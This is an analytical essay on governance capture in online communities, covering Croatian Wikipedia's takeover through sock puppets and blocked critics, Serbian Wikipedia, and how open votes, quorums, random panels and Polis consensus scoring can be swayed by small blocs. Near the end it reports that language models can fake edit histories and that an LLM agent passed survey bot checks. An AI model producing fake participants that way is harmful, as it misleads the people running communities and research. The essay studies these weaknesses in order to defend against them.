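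Unequal participation is among the best-supported findings about online communities. Researchers have found it on nearly every collaborative site they have examined, and Jankowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 1% of Wikipedia's editors wrote 77% of it. Defenders of active members can accept this evidence without giving up their position.

There is moderate evidence that the people in charge hold different views from other members, and it is strongest on how much say members should have. On party politics, the two groups' average views are close, although moderators remove political opponents' comments more readily. Hardly anyone has directly compared the groups' views on the ordinary matters most rules cover, such as spoilers, formatting or off-topic posts.

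The evidence that members reject their community's rules is weak, and the best direct study suggests that most members support them. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, surveyed 798 members of a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. For four of the five rules, all written by moderators, more than 70% of respondents rated their support at four or five out of five. The results held after the researchers adjusted for differences between the respondents and the subreddit's users.

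This evidence comes from only one subreddit, however, and an unusually reflective one. Koshy and colleagues approached the moderators of 20 large communities, most of whom were uncomfortable about sharing their private records. Moderators who constantly quarrel with their members have more reason to refuse such a study. People who hated the rules enough to leave were also less likely to answer the survey. A survey about existing rules can also miss what those rules leave out. *The Language of Approval* (2025) compared the guidelines of five successful subreddits with the kinds of writing that earned upvotes there, and found that none of the rules explained how to make a contribution that members would welcome.

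The members of r/ChangeMyView were much less happy with enforcement. Koshy and colleagues asked them what should happen to a total of 1,876 comments that other users had reported. The correlation between members' opinions and moderators' actual decisions ranged from about 0.14 to 0.45, depending on the rule, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Members did only slightly better when they tried to predict the moderators' decisions, and they greatly underestimated how often moderators removed comments. So they liked the rules partly because they had a different idea of what the rules meant in practice. A random sample of members might well have written much the same five rules, and the disputes over individual comments would have continued.

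## How a small group took over Croatian Wikipedia

From about 2011 to 2020, a few administrators of Croatian Wikipedia used their position against the other editors, whereas most members of r/ChangeMyView liked the rules that a few moderators had written. The Croatian case is the best-documented capture of an online community, partly because Wikipedia publicly records nearly every edit and partly because people complained about the administrators for so long.

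Each language edition of Wikipedia writes its own policies and chooses its own officers, within a few shared principles. Besides administrators, an edition may have bureaucrats, who appoint administrators, and checkusers, who can look up technical data such as the internet address behind an account. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that runs Wikipedia, seldom interferes. The Croatian edition had millions of readers, but in 2014 only about 150 people made more than five edits a month.

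In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2024) used interviews with 15 people to reconstruct the takeover. The interviewees included editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions and volunteers who work across many editions.

### From the founders to a closed circle

The editors who founded the Croatian edition in 2003 became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. An editor who was there said that the new leader wanted to "rule Wikipedia". For a while this person was practically the only active bureaucrat, so anyone who hoped to become an administrator had to stay on good terms with the leader's circle. Until then, events resembled the ordinary cases behind the iron law of oligarchy, in which volunteers drift away and those who stay gain control.

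A second administrator then built up what one interviewee, a volunteer steward elected to hold powers across all Wikipedia editions, called a "personality cult". The administrator also set up private channels on services such as Discord and Telegram. A former Croatian editor said that the group settled its position on a question privately and then presented it on the site as if everyone agreed. Other editors could still comment on the public page, but the group had already made the decision. The steward objected to making important decisions in private, but not to every private conversation. Editors preparing a case against someone, for example, may have good reason to collect evidence out of sight.

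According to the steward, the second administrator used the same channels to install friendly administrators and two checkusers. The checkusers were especially useful because the group was rigging administrator elections with sock puppets, extra accounts run by one person pretending to be several. A checkuser can often expose sock puppets by noticing that supposedly unrelated accounts connect from the same address. The steward said that one of the Croatian checkusers instead fabricated data to clear the second administrator during an investigation. One administrator, username Kubura, ran about eighty accounts. With only 150 or so regular editors, even twenty extra votes could easily decide an election.

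The administrators also blocked their critics. The Croatian edition had no written policy on when to block someone, so administrators could use almost any excuse. One blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, citing a policy against hate speech. One interviewee, who wrote on subjects the administrators disliked, found that they kept deleting the edits over points of language or style. Another said that editors were easily "proclaimed a bot". Blocking also helped the group keep control, because blocked editors could not vote against the administrator who had blocked them.

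The article on Jasenovac shows how the group used this control. Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave known deniers' much lower victim counts the same weight as historians' estimates.

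The wider community's wishes are harder to establish. Nobody surveyed the Croatian edition's readers, and some may have liked what they read. But the group forged votes and silenced critics, which it would have had little need to do if it had been confident of its support. Editors who had left in disgust also began to return once the group lost power.

### Why it took so long to end

*Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in the volunteer newspaper the Signpost, dates the first complaints by editors to about 2007 and the first news stories to 2010. The Daily Dot (2013) told readers abroad that a small group of administrators had gradually taken over the site. In September 2013, Croatia's education minister advised pupils and students to use other editions. Editors also opened a public discussion, called a request for comment, on Meta, the site for problems that concern more than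 one Wikipedia edition. The group still kept control of Croatian Wikipedia for another seven years.

Complaining on the Croatian edition was almost useless because the accused administrators ran the procedures. On Meta-Wiki, volunteers from elsewhere had to judge a dispute about Balkan history, and most of them couldn't read the articles. The group made this harder by playing down facts, pointing to other people's faults and attacking the critics' reputations. An outsider with little time could easily have concluded that both sides were equally bad. Wikipedia's policy of respecting each edition's independence, which protects communities from ignorant meddling, also made it harder for outsiders to act against the administrators.

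The Foundation had the legal power to step in much earlier. In an August 2021 mailing-list discussion, Mike Godwin, once the Foundation's general counsel, rejected the inference that it had lacked moral courage. He pointed out that people worried less about disinformation a decade earlier. That is a fair explanation for 2011 but a poor one for the years after 2013, because a government minister had already denounced the site by then.

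Volunteers started the campaign that finally succeeded. *December discussions around the wiki* (Smallbones and Bri, 2019) reported that the editor GregorB described the situation in the Signpost in August 2019 and opened another request for comment that October. A separate request about Kubura ended in November 2020 with a global ban, which bars a person from every Wikimedia project. The request found that the administrators had inserted disinformation and used sock puppets and other abusive tactics. Blablubbs, a participant, said Kubura had an "army of socks". The sock puppets probably made the case easier for outsiders to judge, since people with no view on Croatian history can still see what is wrong with one person voting many times.

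Other members of the group lost their administrator rights by March 2021. Volunteers banned Kubura months before the Foundation published its findings, though The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* credits the Foundation with the ban. Smallbones later wrote that the volunteers deserved "ten times all the credit", after ten years of trying with little help from the Foundation.

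### The Foundation's assessment

The Foundation began planning an investigation while volunteers were still discussing Kubura's ban. It hired an outside expert on disinformation, a native speaker of Serbo-Croatian who stayed anonymous, presumably to avoid harassment. The expert started work in February 2021, and the Foundation published the assessment that June.

The assessment concluded that a group of administrators held undue control over Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020 and deliberately distorted articles to match the views of Croatia's radical right. It described the group as apparently made up of real-life friends, ideological sympathisers and political allies. They used their positions to recruit like-minded contributors, ban dissenters, manipulate elections and undermine the procedures for resolving disputes. The expert called this "project capture", by analogy with state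 capture.

The expert largely blamed a decision in the early 2000s to create separate national editions. Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can understand one another, and a single Serbo-Croatian edition had existed since January 2002, but the national editions followed within about a year. Editors then sorted themselves by point of view, and each new edition lost many of the people who might have objected to its version of events. The assessment recommended that the Croatian edition rebuild its self-government with outside help, that it choose administrators jointly with the neighbouring editions, and that the communities consider reuniting. The Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions were still separate in 2026.

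The expert also criticised the oversight of the Croatian edition, saying that discussions on Meta had failed to fix the problem and that complainants had no adequate alternative. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks", particularly those of splitting a shared language between several editions.

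Removing the group did not fully restore the community. According to the assessment, the banned administrators might return under new accounts. A newer administrator told Kharazian and colleagues that fighting vandalism left little time for writing rules, and at the end of October 2022 a blocking policy was still a proposal. Editing picked up after 2020, with more than 200 people making at least five edits a month, but by July 2024 that number had fallen to about 135.

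### What Serbian Wikipedia did differently

Serbian and Bosnian Wikipedia came out of the same split into national editions as Croatian Wikipedia, so Kharazian and colleagues thought the split could not fully explain the takeover. All of these editions contained some nationalist bias, but only the Croatian one seemed to have lost control of its elections, discipline and means of settling disputes. The researchers interviewed five people with Croatian experience, four with Serbian experience, five who worked mainly across editions and one editor from English Wikipedia. From these interviews, they proposed three factors that affect how likely a group is to take over an edition.

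One factor was Croatian Wikipedia's value as a target. The Croatian and Serbian editions each reached about four million devices a month, and nationalist versions of history appealed to some of their editors and readers. The Bosnian edition reached about one million. The Serbo-Croatian edition reached two million but was not tied to any one nation, and a Serbian editor called it a place for "outcasts". Someone who wanted to change what Croats believe about the war would have gained little by taking over the Serbo-Croatian edition.

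The next factor is bureaucratic openness, Kharazian and colleagues' term for how easily people outside the founding group can rise to office. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia described an early policy under which anyone who stayed and edited for a month would become an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months would become a bureaucrat. The policy gave many people the power to appoint others before any of them had much reason to keep it to themselves. It also brought in people who disagreed. One editor put the split between liberals and right-wingers at about "50-50", and another said that no clan ever got the upper hand. Kharazian and colleagues cite research by Shi and others in which politically mixed groups of editors produced better articles on politics than like-minded groups did.

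The early Serbian policy would be reckless in many communities now. If a small gardening forum had that policy, ten employees of a seed company could join and all be appointing moderators by the end of the second month. Kharazian and colleagues accept that openness also lets in harmful contributors, but they argue that openness worked on Serbian Wikipedia because the edition also developed formal rules, the third factor.

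Those rules cover how administrators get their powers and how they lose them. Serbian Wikipedia has a written procedure for removing an administrator who abuses the position or loses the community's confidence. Its detailed blocking policy says that blocks are for preventing damage, not for punishing people. In June 2021, Croatian Wikipedia's page on administrators had no procedure for removing them. It contained a few paragraphs on their role, a list of past and present administrators, and a quotation from Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, against treating them as all-powerful.

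Kharazian and colleagues also count outside organisations as part of this third factor. Wikimedia Serbia, a legally registered association of volunteers, ran outreach and education projects. Such associations normally stay out of article content, but their legal obligations and public activities bring scrutiny, so a takeover is more likely to be noticed. They can also attract people who have run organisations before. The Croatian edition developed few projects of this kind and relied mainly on people who edited pages.

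The three factors combine as follows in the researchers' model.

| How the edition is run | Risk if it is a valuable target | Risk if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Office open to newcomers, formal rules | Low (Serbian Wikipedia) | Lowest |
| Office open to newcomers, personal ties | Moderate | Low |
| Office closed to newcomers, formal rules | Moderate | Low |
| Office closed to newcomers, personal ties | Highest (Croatian Wikipedia) | Low |

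A community can seldom do much to reduce its value as a target, and would hardly want to become less useful, but it can do something about the other two, preferably before anyone tries to take it over. The steward thought that private groups posed little danger to English Wikipedia because it had established structures that a newcomer would find hard to subvert. The Croatian group started before such structures existed there.

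### Conditions on who may vote

Serbian Wikipedia also limits who can vote for administrators. A voter's account must have been active for at least three months and have made a certain number of recent edits. These conditions are aimed at sock puppets like those the Croatian group used.

Suppose the gardening forum required accounts to be three months old and to have made ten recent posts. To outvote the 60 regular voters, the seed company would have to create 61 accounts at least three months before the vote and write 610 gardening posts, without anyone noticing that dozens of new members wrote alike. The waiting period helps most in sudden disputes, because neither side can recruit voters in time. It does little against a group willing to wait, as the Croatian administrators were.

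The requirement for recent edits made sense when producing them took human effort. A language model can now write 610 plausible posts about tomatoes in minutes, so an edit count is much weaker evidence of effort than it was when the Croatian group was active. The age of an account is harder to fake, but someone can buy an old account or keep a few in reserve. A community still needs people who can check whether several accounts belong to one person, and those people must be independent of the candidates. Even if Croatian Wikipedia had copied the Serbian voting rules word for word, friendly checkusers could still have let the sock puppets through.

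Voting conditions also exclude honest people. Someone who joined last week, or who reads every day but never posts, may have a good opinion about the mushroom rule. Strict conditions give more power to people who are already active, and a group in control can raise the threshold until few others qualify. Three months and a modest number of edits seems a reasonable compromise for choosing an administrator, because administrators hold office long after the vote. A forum that wants to know whether its rules suit ordinary members would do better to survey a sample of them.

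### How far the comparison can be trusted

Kharazian and colleagues compared one captured edition with one that seemed to have escaped capture. The two differed in both openness and formal rules, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more or whether either would have been enough alone. No valuable edition in the study had only one of the two, and the model's two "moderate" ratings are therefore reasonable guesses.

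The missing rules may also have been a result of the capture. A group that benefits from the lack of a procedure for removing administrators is unlikely to write one, so the Croatian page would probably have been bare in June 2021, after ten years of the group's rule, however the takeover began. Comparing the two editions' rule pages from around 2007, before the group was secure, would be a better test.

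Most of the evidence about the early years comes from people's memories, collected in interviews between April and October 2022, after the outcome was known. The account of Serbian Wikipedia's generous promotions comes from the founder who introduced them, who also said that the Croatian edition had practically one active bureaucrat. Only two of the Croatian interviewees had been editing when the second generation took over. Kharazian and colleagues wrote to two former Croatian administrators said to have played key roles, but neither replied. The interviews were in English, which excluded editors who work only in their own language.

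Interviewees can misremember even simple things. One described the Serbo-Croatian edition as the least read of the four, although it had twice the Bosnian edition's readership by the researchers' own figures. However, the researchers also machine-translated discussions from the Croatian and Serbian editions and found the same themes. The account of how the group operated is better supported than the account of its causes, because the Foundation's expert and the volunteers who banned Kubura reached similar conclusions independently of the interviews.

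Serbian Wikipedia had more people to defend it. From 2016 it averaged 318 active editors a month, compared with 181 on the Croatian edition. Much of the gap is because Serbian has more native speakers (about 7.3 million, against 4.9 million), but the Serbian edition also had more active editors per million speakers (about 44, against 37). The capture may have caused some of the remaining difference, since several interviewees said the hostile atmosphere had driven people away. Size cannot fully explain why the Croatian edition was captured, because the Bosnian edition averaged only 44 active editors and apparently escaped. In the researchers' model, the Bosnian edition escaped because capturing it was not worth the effort.

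The most serious doubt is whether Serbian Wikipedia escaped capture at all. The Foundation's 2021 assessment described it as susceptible to nationalist bias and historical revisionism. A reader of Bri and Bayer's early 2024 review of the study, *Croatian takeover was enabled by "lack of bureaucratic openness"*, replied that the Serbian edition "absolutely did not escape a similar fate". The Serbian magazine Vreme questioned the edition's neutrality later that year, and in 2025 another magazine, Radar, reported that Serbian Wikipedia's articles about anti-corruption protests used language favourable to the government.

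On March 30, 2026 the Foundation banned at least six Serbian Wikipedia editors from all its projects. It published no reasons. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) lists three administrators among them, two of whom were also bureaucrats, who could appoint other administrators. An experienced Serbian editor told the Signpost anonymously that the six had no apparent connection with each other and included supporters of the government, opponents of it and people with little interest in politics, though many outside reports treated them as a nationalist faction.

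These bans weaken the study's comparison, but they do not prove that a group had captured Serbian Wikipedia, because articles can be biased and administrators can misbehave without anyone controlling the elections. The Foundation removed the three administrators even though the edition had its own procedure for doing so. The community may still have trusted them, the procedure may have stopped working, or the Foundation may have acted on private evidence that other editors could not see. The edition may also have become less open, since it had more than 700,000 articles but only 11 active administrators in April 2026. Its policy of promoting people after a month in the early 2000s is weak evidence of how easily anyone could be promoted twenty years later.

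The Foundation acted much more decisively than in the Croatian case but explained itself less. A board member of Wikimedia Serbia said that neither he nor the association knew how the bans had come about. Secrecy may protect witnesses, which is a good reason for it when editors fear retaliation. But Serbian editors then cannot tell which conduct to avoid or judge whether the Foundation was right, so the bans have little throughput legitimacy.

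### Complaints on other editions

Editors of other Wikipedias have described similar trouble. On Azerbaijani Wikipedia, they complained of abusive blocks, sock puppets, decisions made in WhatsApp and Facebook groups, and revisionist articles about the Armenian genocide. Their request for comment closed in July 2019 with the removal of one administrator, and a steward acknowledged that the underlying problems would need more work. Kharazian and colleagues also mention reports about the Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions, in varying detail. Complaints are much weaker evidence than an investigation, because editors who lose an argument sometimes call the winners a cabal.

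In September 2021 the Foundation banned seven users from mainland China, and 12 others lost their administrator rights. Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021) reports that canvassing in elections was among the problems. The Foundation also feared that someone could attack the community by extorting or persecuting identifiable people who had access to personal information. On the Croatian edition, the danger was that a dishonest checkuser could help rig an election. In a country that punishes dissent, even an honest checkuser might reveal an editor's identity under threat, and that editor could go to prison. Foundation bans were rare at the time, totaling 93 users since 2012. In December 2022 it banned another 16 in the Middle East and North Africa, including seven administrators of Arabic Wikipedia, over what it described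 as conflicts of interest.

The Chinese case also tests whether a shared edition protects against capture. Chinese Wikipedia never split. Software converts the text between simplified and traditional characters, and a policy tells editors to avoid writing from one region's viewpoint. Bri and Bayer wonder whether similar measures could have protected the Croatian edition. They might have helped, since editors from Belgrade and Sarajevo would have seen the article on Jasenovac. But the Chinese edition had these measures and still suffered what the Foundation called infiltration, so reuniting the Balkan editions would not guarantee protection. The Chinese government's hostility to Wikipedia makes the two cases hard to compare.

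### What applies to a forum with a model

The research group behind the study expects similar threats on other self-governed sites. Community Data Science Collective's *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture* mentions the decentralised rivals of Facebook and X, where communities also choose their own rules and leaders. Some of the Croatian experience applies to any such community, including one whose rules an AI model enforces.

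A group could secure its position on another forum in almost the same way. The Croatian group gained control over appointments, then over the people who checked accounts, and so over the elections that might have removed it. A forum can make this harder by giving those jobs to people who do not depend on each other for their positions. Reddit has one advantage, because the company keeps the technical data about accounts and a moderator cannot appoint a friend to interpret it. But a subreddit's founder starts out with the control over appointments that the Croatian group had to work for, and users cannot vote the founder out.

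Rules that bind the people in charge matter at least as much when a model enforces the community's rules. Rules Hub does not check whether moderators followed a fair procedure when they wrote those rules or banned somebody. A gardening forum could enforce its civility rule very consistently and still have no way to remove a moderator who abused it.

The Croatian group mostly exploited gaps and vague rules, and relied on friendly administrators to watch recent changes and delete what they disliked, day after day. A model could do this work, but only with a written instruction. The group would have had to publish a rule against criticising administrators or hope that the model would interpret "hate speech" as broadly as they did. An explicit rule would at least have given critics evidence to show outsiders.

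Other parts of the story depend on Wikipedia being an encyclopedia. The Croatian edition was valuable to a political movement because it was the obvious Croatian reference work and search engines sent people to it. Few forums would be as useful. Critics could also judge its articles by the standards of neutrality and reliable sourcing that all editions share, and anyone could compare its article on Jasenovac with the German one. Forums don't have to be neutral, and there is no correct rule on off-topic posts that critics could look up in another language.

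Wikipedia's public records helped too. Editors could show who had deleted what, who had blocked whom and what the rule page had said on a given day, even years later. On many forums, ordinary members cannot see removed posts or earlier versions of the rules. The gardeners would need access to both to build a case as strong as the one Croatian editors eventually made.

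## How selection and voting rules help or hinder a small bloc

The group that ran Croatian Wikipedia rigged elections with fake accounts, but a bloc can often win an honest vote because so few other people take part. Suppose the gardening forum has 100,000 members, and a seed company has persuaded 2,000 of them to support a ban on recommending its competitors. The forum and its figures are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same anywhere.

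### Open votes and random invitations

The company reminds its supporters to vote, and half of them do. Of the other 98,000 members, many of whom have no idea that a vote is on, 1% take part. The bloc casts 1,000 votes and everyone else casts 980, so the bloc has 50.5% and wins even if every other voter opposes the ban. If a bloc makes up a share b of the members and votes at a rate t, while the rest vote at a rate u, its share of the votes is

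bt / (bt + (1 − b)u).

On this forum, the other members outnumber the bloc by 49 to 1, but the bloc's members are 50 times as likely to vote, so the bloc can expect to cast just over half the votes.

A bloc rarely faces unanimous opposition, so it can usually win with far fewer people. If 40% of the other voters like the ban, perhaps because they are tired of adverts, the other votes split 392 to 588. The bloc then needs only 197 votes, which it can get from 394 supporters, or about 0.4% of the membership.

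Higher turnout among the other members would reduce the bloc's influence. If 5% of them voted, the bloc's share of the vote would fall to 17%. Voter eligibility rules like Serbian Wikipedia's can increase the bloc's share by keeping out casual members.

The same formula applies when the forum invites members at random to fill a 60-seat panel, except that t and u are the rates at which people accept. Suppose half of the invited bloc members accept, and 5% of the others. The forum would have to send about 1,017 invitations. About 20 would go to bloc members, and about 10 of them would accept.

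| Procedure | Bloc members taking part | Others taking part | Bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open vote, 1% of others vote | 1,000 | 980 | 50.5% |
| Open vote, 5% of others vote | 1,000 | 4,900 | 17% |
| Random panel, 5% of others accept | about 10 | about 50 | 17% |
| Random panel, everyone accepts | about 1 | about 59 | 2% |

A lottery therefore protects the forum only as far as ordinary members accept their invitations. Organisers often correct for refusals by matching the panel to the population on age or gender, but that doesn't help here because no forum records its members' loyalty to a seed company. Paying people, meeting at convenient times and following up with those who don't reply would help more.

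Even with a low acceptance rate, the panel has an advantage over the open vote that gave the company the same 17%. Another 100 recruits would bring the company 50 more votes in the open vote but less than half a seat on the panel. Its ten people on the panel of 60 would also need 21 of the other 50 to agree with them to pass anything, although if they arrive with the same prepared arguments, they may well persuade some of the rest.

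### Quorums, and what happens when they fail

A forum can also refuse to change a rule unless enough members vote. The open vote above drew 1,980 people out of 100,000. With a quorum of 5%, or 5,000 voters, that vote would fail and the seed company wouldn't get its ban.

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook put a proposed change to its policies to a user vote if the proposal drew more than 7,000 substantive comments, according to DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012). Facebook promised to obey the result if more than 30% of active users took part. It held three votes, and all fell far short of that quorum.

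| Vote | Users | Votes cast | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | about 200 million | over 600,000 | about 0.3% | 74% for the new documents |
| June 2012 | over 900 million | 342,632 | under 0.04% | 87% for keeping the existing ones |
| December 2012 | over 1 billion | 668,872 | under 0.07% | 88% for keeping the existing ones |

Facebook adopted the new documents after every user vote. In 2009 voters supported them, as ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009) reported, and the company waived its turnout threshold. Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) noted that Facebook would consider the result valid "this time". In June 2012 voters rejected the company's proposals, and Facebook treated the result as advisory, as Benton's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* records. It did the same in December,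 when one proposal was to abolish the votes.

The gardeners' quorum and Facebook's differ in what happens when too few people vote. On the gardening forum, the old rules stay in place, so anyone who wants a change has to get people to turn out. If the decision instead falls to whoever runs the site, as it did at Facebook, the quorum protects the operator. Facebook had proposed the changes itself, so it lost nothing when users stayed away.

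Facebook had a case for requiring a quorum. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, wrote that the company had publicised the December vote through emails and news feeds. The 589,141 opponents were still less than 0.06% of its users, and without a quorum, a group that small could have dictated the privacy policy of a billion people. But low turnout didn't show that the other users disagreed with the voters. Facebook could have checked whether they did for very little money by polling a thousand users drawn at random.

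Facebook's growth also made the thresholds work less well. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* pointed out that 7,000 comments had become too easy to reach and 30% turnout harder. In 2009 a vote needed a comment from about one user in 29,000, and by late 2012 from one in 143,000. Over the same period the quorum rose from 60 million people to 300 million, which made winning a vote practically impossible. In June 2012, *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) had already announced a review of the process and pointed to regulators in the United States and Ireland as a new source of accountability.

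Even when a quorum is reachable, a small bloc can defeat a rule by not voting. Suppose 4,000 gardeners want a rule that members must disclose who employs them, and 1,500 people connected with the seed company oppose it. If everybody votes, turnout is 5,500, the quorum is met and the rule passes. If the 1,500 abstain, turnout is 4,000, which is below the quorum, and the rule fails. Italian politicians who oppose a referendum often urge their supporters not to vote for this reason, since most referendums there need half the electorate to take part. The forum could instead require a minimum number of votes in favour, say 3,000. The disclosure rule would then pass whether or not its opponents voted, and the seed company's 1,000 votes would still be too few to pass its ban.

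Every kind of quorum favours the rules already in force, including any that a bloc wrote when the forum was small. If the seed company won its ban years ago, when there were 60 voters, a quorum now makes the ban harder to repeal.

### Requiring agreement across groups

Turnout matters less if a rule needs support from people who usually disagree. Group-aware consensus, the score that selected the principles in Collective Constitutional AI, works this way. For a statement s and opinion groups numbered 1 to k, Huang and colleagues calculated

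GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × … × P(agree | group k, s),

where each P is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. Polis estimates it as the group's "agree" votes plus one, divided by all its votes on the statement plus two. The additions keep the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and stop a handful of early votes from pushing it to 0% or 100%.

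Each group counts equally in the product, whether it contains 30 people or 3,000. If the seed company brings another thousand supporters and they all land in one group, they can raise only that group's figure. But because every figure is below one, each additional group lowers the score. The cut-off of 0.723 in Collective Constitutional AI would therefore be harder to reach with more groups.

| Opinion groups | Score if 90% of every group agrees | Agreement each group needs to reach 0.723 |
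|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.810 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.656 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.590 | 94% |

Because the groups' support rates are multiplied together, a statement that 90% of every group supports would have passed with three groups and failed with four. Organisers could avoid this by taking the kth root of the product, where k is the number of groups, which gives 0.9 however many groups there are.

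The veto is deliberate, and the root would not remove it. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, explains in *Group Informed Consensus* that one small group united against a statement can keep its score down even if every other group supports it unanimously. Suppose 20 people from the seed company form their own group and all reject the disclosure rule. Their estimated agreement is 1/22, or under 5%, so the rule's score can't exceed 0.05 even if thousands of other gardeners support it.

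The same 20 people would have little chance of adding a rule. If they all support the ban on rivals but only 30% of each of two larger groups do, the ban scores less than 0.09. They would do better inside a large group, where they could help a statement that was already close to the cut-off. For example, a hundred bloc members in a group of 500 could raise its agreement from 82% to nearly 86%. If there were only one other group and 85% of it agreed, the statement's score would rise from about 0.70 to 0.73, just above the cut-off.

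Whether the veto is good depends on who holds it. The same formula would let twenty gay gardeners block a rule against mentioning same-sex partners and let the seed company block a rule on disclosure. A bloc that the existing rules already suit needs only a veto.

### Would a small bloc get its own group?

Polis groups participants using only their votes, as Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis*. It first drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, so supporters who come only to back the company's ban don't count. It then uses principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most, to place the remaining participants on a flat map where people who voted alike are close together. Finally, it uses a method called k-means to try dividing the map into two, three, four or five groups, and keeps the number that separates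 people most cleanly. To stop this number from changing back and forth as votes arrive, Polis adopts a new one only after it has come out best four times in a row.

Grouping participants by their votes tends to pick up broad divisions, as it did in a 2015 consultation in Taiwan on whether and how to regulate Uber. Of nearly 2,000 participants, 1,238 remained after the organisers had removed some statements and the software had dropped people with too few votes. They formed two groups, for and against Uber. That division accounted for 22% of the variation in their votes, and the next most important direction for only 6.2%. If about 25 people, or 2% of those remaining, had disagreed with the others about a single rule, they would barely have changed the map of opinion, and the k-means clustering algorithm would probably have put them in one of the two large groups.

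The same would probably happen to most small blocs. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) collected the voting records of 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters. Of the 114 that reported a number of groups, 85 had only two. In a transcript published by SayIt, a Taiwanese speaker recalled Polis's designer promising that a group of five would stay visible beside one of tens of thousands. Polis does display groups this way, but only if it first sorts the five into a group of their own.

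A bloc could improve its chances by voting together, and against everyone else, on dozens of statements besides the one it cares about. It would then form a tight cluster far from other voters, which is the pattern the software is designed to detect. The method therefore gives the most protection to people who disagree with everyone else on many statements, or who coordinate their votes to look as if they do, and the least to an ordinary minority with one serious objection.

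The number of groups isn't very stable either. Polis starts each calculation from the result of the previous one, so the outcome depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone and got a different number in 42 of 112 conversations, usually a higher one. Neither number is necessarily more correct, but when statements are ranked by group-aware consensus, the order of the votes may decide whether a rule passes. The Computational Democracy Project itself warns that the score can vary a lot with how the groups are drawn.

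Organisers can instead define the groups in advance. Three of the teams that OpenAI funded in 2023 looked for proposals with strong support across polarised groups, and one of them reported its results by political party. When the groups are fixed, a small interest such as a seed company can't gain a veto by forming a group of its own. But the organisers then decide which divisions matter, and any minority they leave out has no veto.

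### Before anyone votes

A bloc that would lose the vote can try to influence what people vote on. The gardeners might vote on "Should we protect members from unverified seed sellers?", which sounds much better than "Should we ban recommending rivals?" Whoever chooses the topic, writes the first statements, and decides which other statements to reject or merge has more power than most voters.

The people who run a Polis conversation, whom Gelauff calls conveners, wrote a median of 23 statements before voting opened, and in 61% of conversations they added more during voting. In about half of conversations, participants' statements appeared only after the convener approved them. Conveners rejected between 45% and 48% of the statements participants submitted, though a few very large conversations account for much of that, and the typical convener rejected far fewer. Polis doesn't tell participants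 whether their statement was approved. A convener who wants to reword a statement must reject it and submit a new version, and the exported data doesn't link the two.

Some evidence suggests that conveners mostly use the power to reject statements as intended. The statements they rejected drew clearly more "pass" votes than others in the same conversation, but not significantly more disagreement, as one would expect if they were removing statements that people found confusing or irrelevant, rather than statements they disliked. This is weak evidence of how a convener with something to gain would behave, and Small and colleagues admit that the site relies on "benevolent moderators". In Collective Constitutional AI, three people merged similar statements independently and then settled their differences, which at least makes it harder for one person to slant the text.

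Early voters also have extra influence. Polis chooses which statement each person sees next, and favours statements that are new, that divide people clearly or that others have agreed with. By Gelauff's calculation, a statement that its first ten voters all supported is 121 times as likely to come up next as one they all rejected, other things being equal. If ten people from the seed company vote first, they can bury the disclosure rule before most gardeners see it. A programming error turned this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, so statements were about equally likely to come up. Comparing conversations from that period with earlier ones would show how much the weighting matters, but nobody seems to have done this.

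### Fake participants

All of these calculations assume that each participant is a real person who takes part once. By default, Polis recognises people by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser, so someone who clears it can take part again as a new participant. Gelauff excluded two of 271 conversations over doubts about the integrity of their votes, but that figure includes only the cases that looked suspicious.

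Fake accounts hurt some procedures more than others. In an open vote, each one adds a vote. For the random panel, they raise the bloc's chance of being invited. If each of the company's 2,000 supporters opened a second account, and half of the 4,000 accounts accepted when invited, the bloc's share of seats would rise from 17% to 29%. Under group-aware consensus, a few dozen accounts that voted alike could form a group with a veto.

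Language models make such accounts much more convincing. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answered online surveys as an invented person and passed nearly all the usual checks for inattentive or automated respondents. This is a particular problem for representative samples, because organisers often recruit them through online survey companies, as Anthropic did in 2023.

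Designers of new systems for public deliberation often leave the problem of fake participants for others to solve. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), which proposes rules for choosing the arguments that voters see, says that its resistance to fake identities is "assumed, not demonstrated". *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (2026) assumes that every voter has proved their identity. A national government could perhaps arrange that, but a forum where people discuss their illnesses or their employers has good reasons not to ask members for proof of identity.

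### What Community Notes shows about faked agreement

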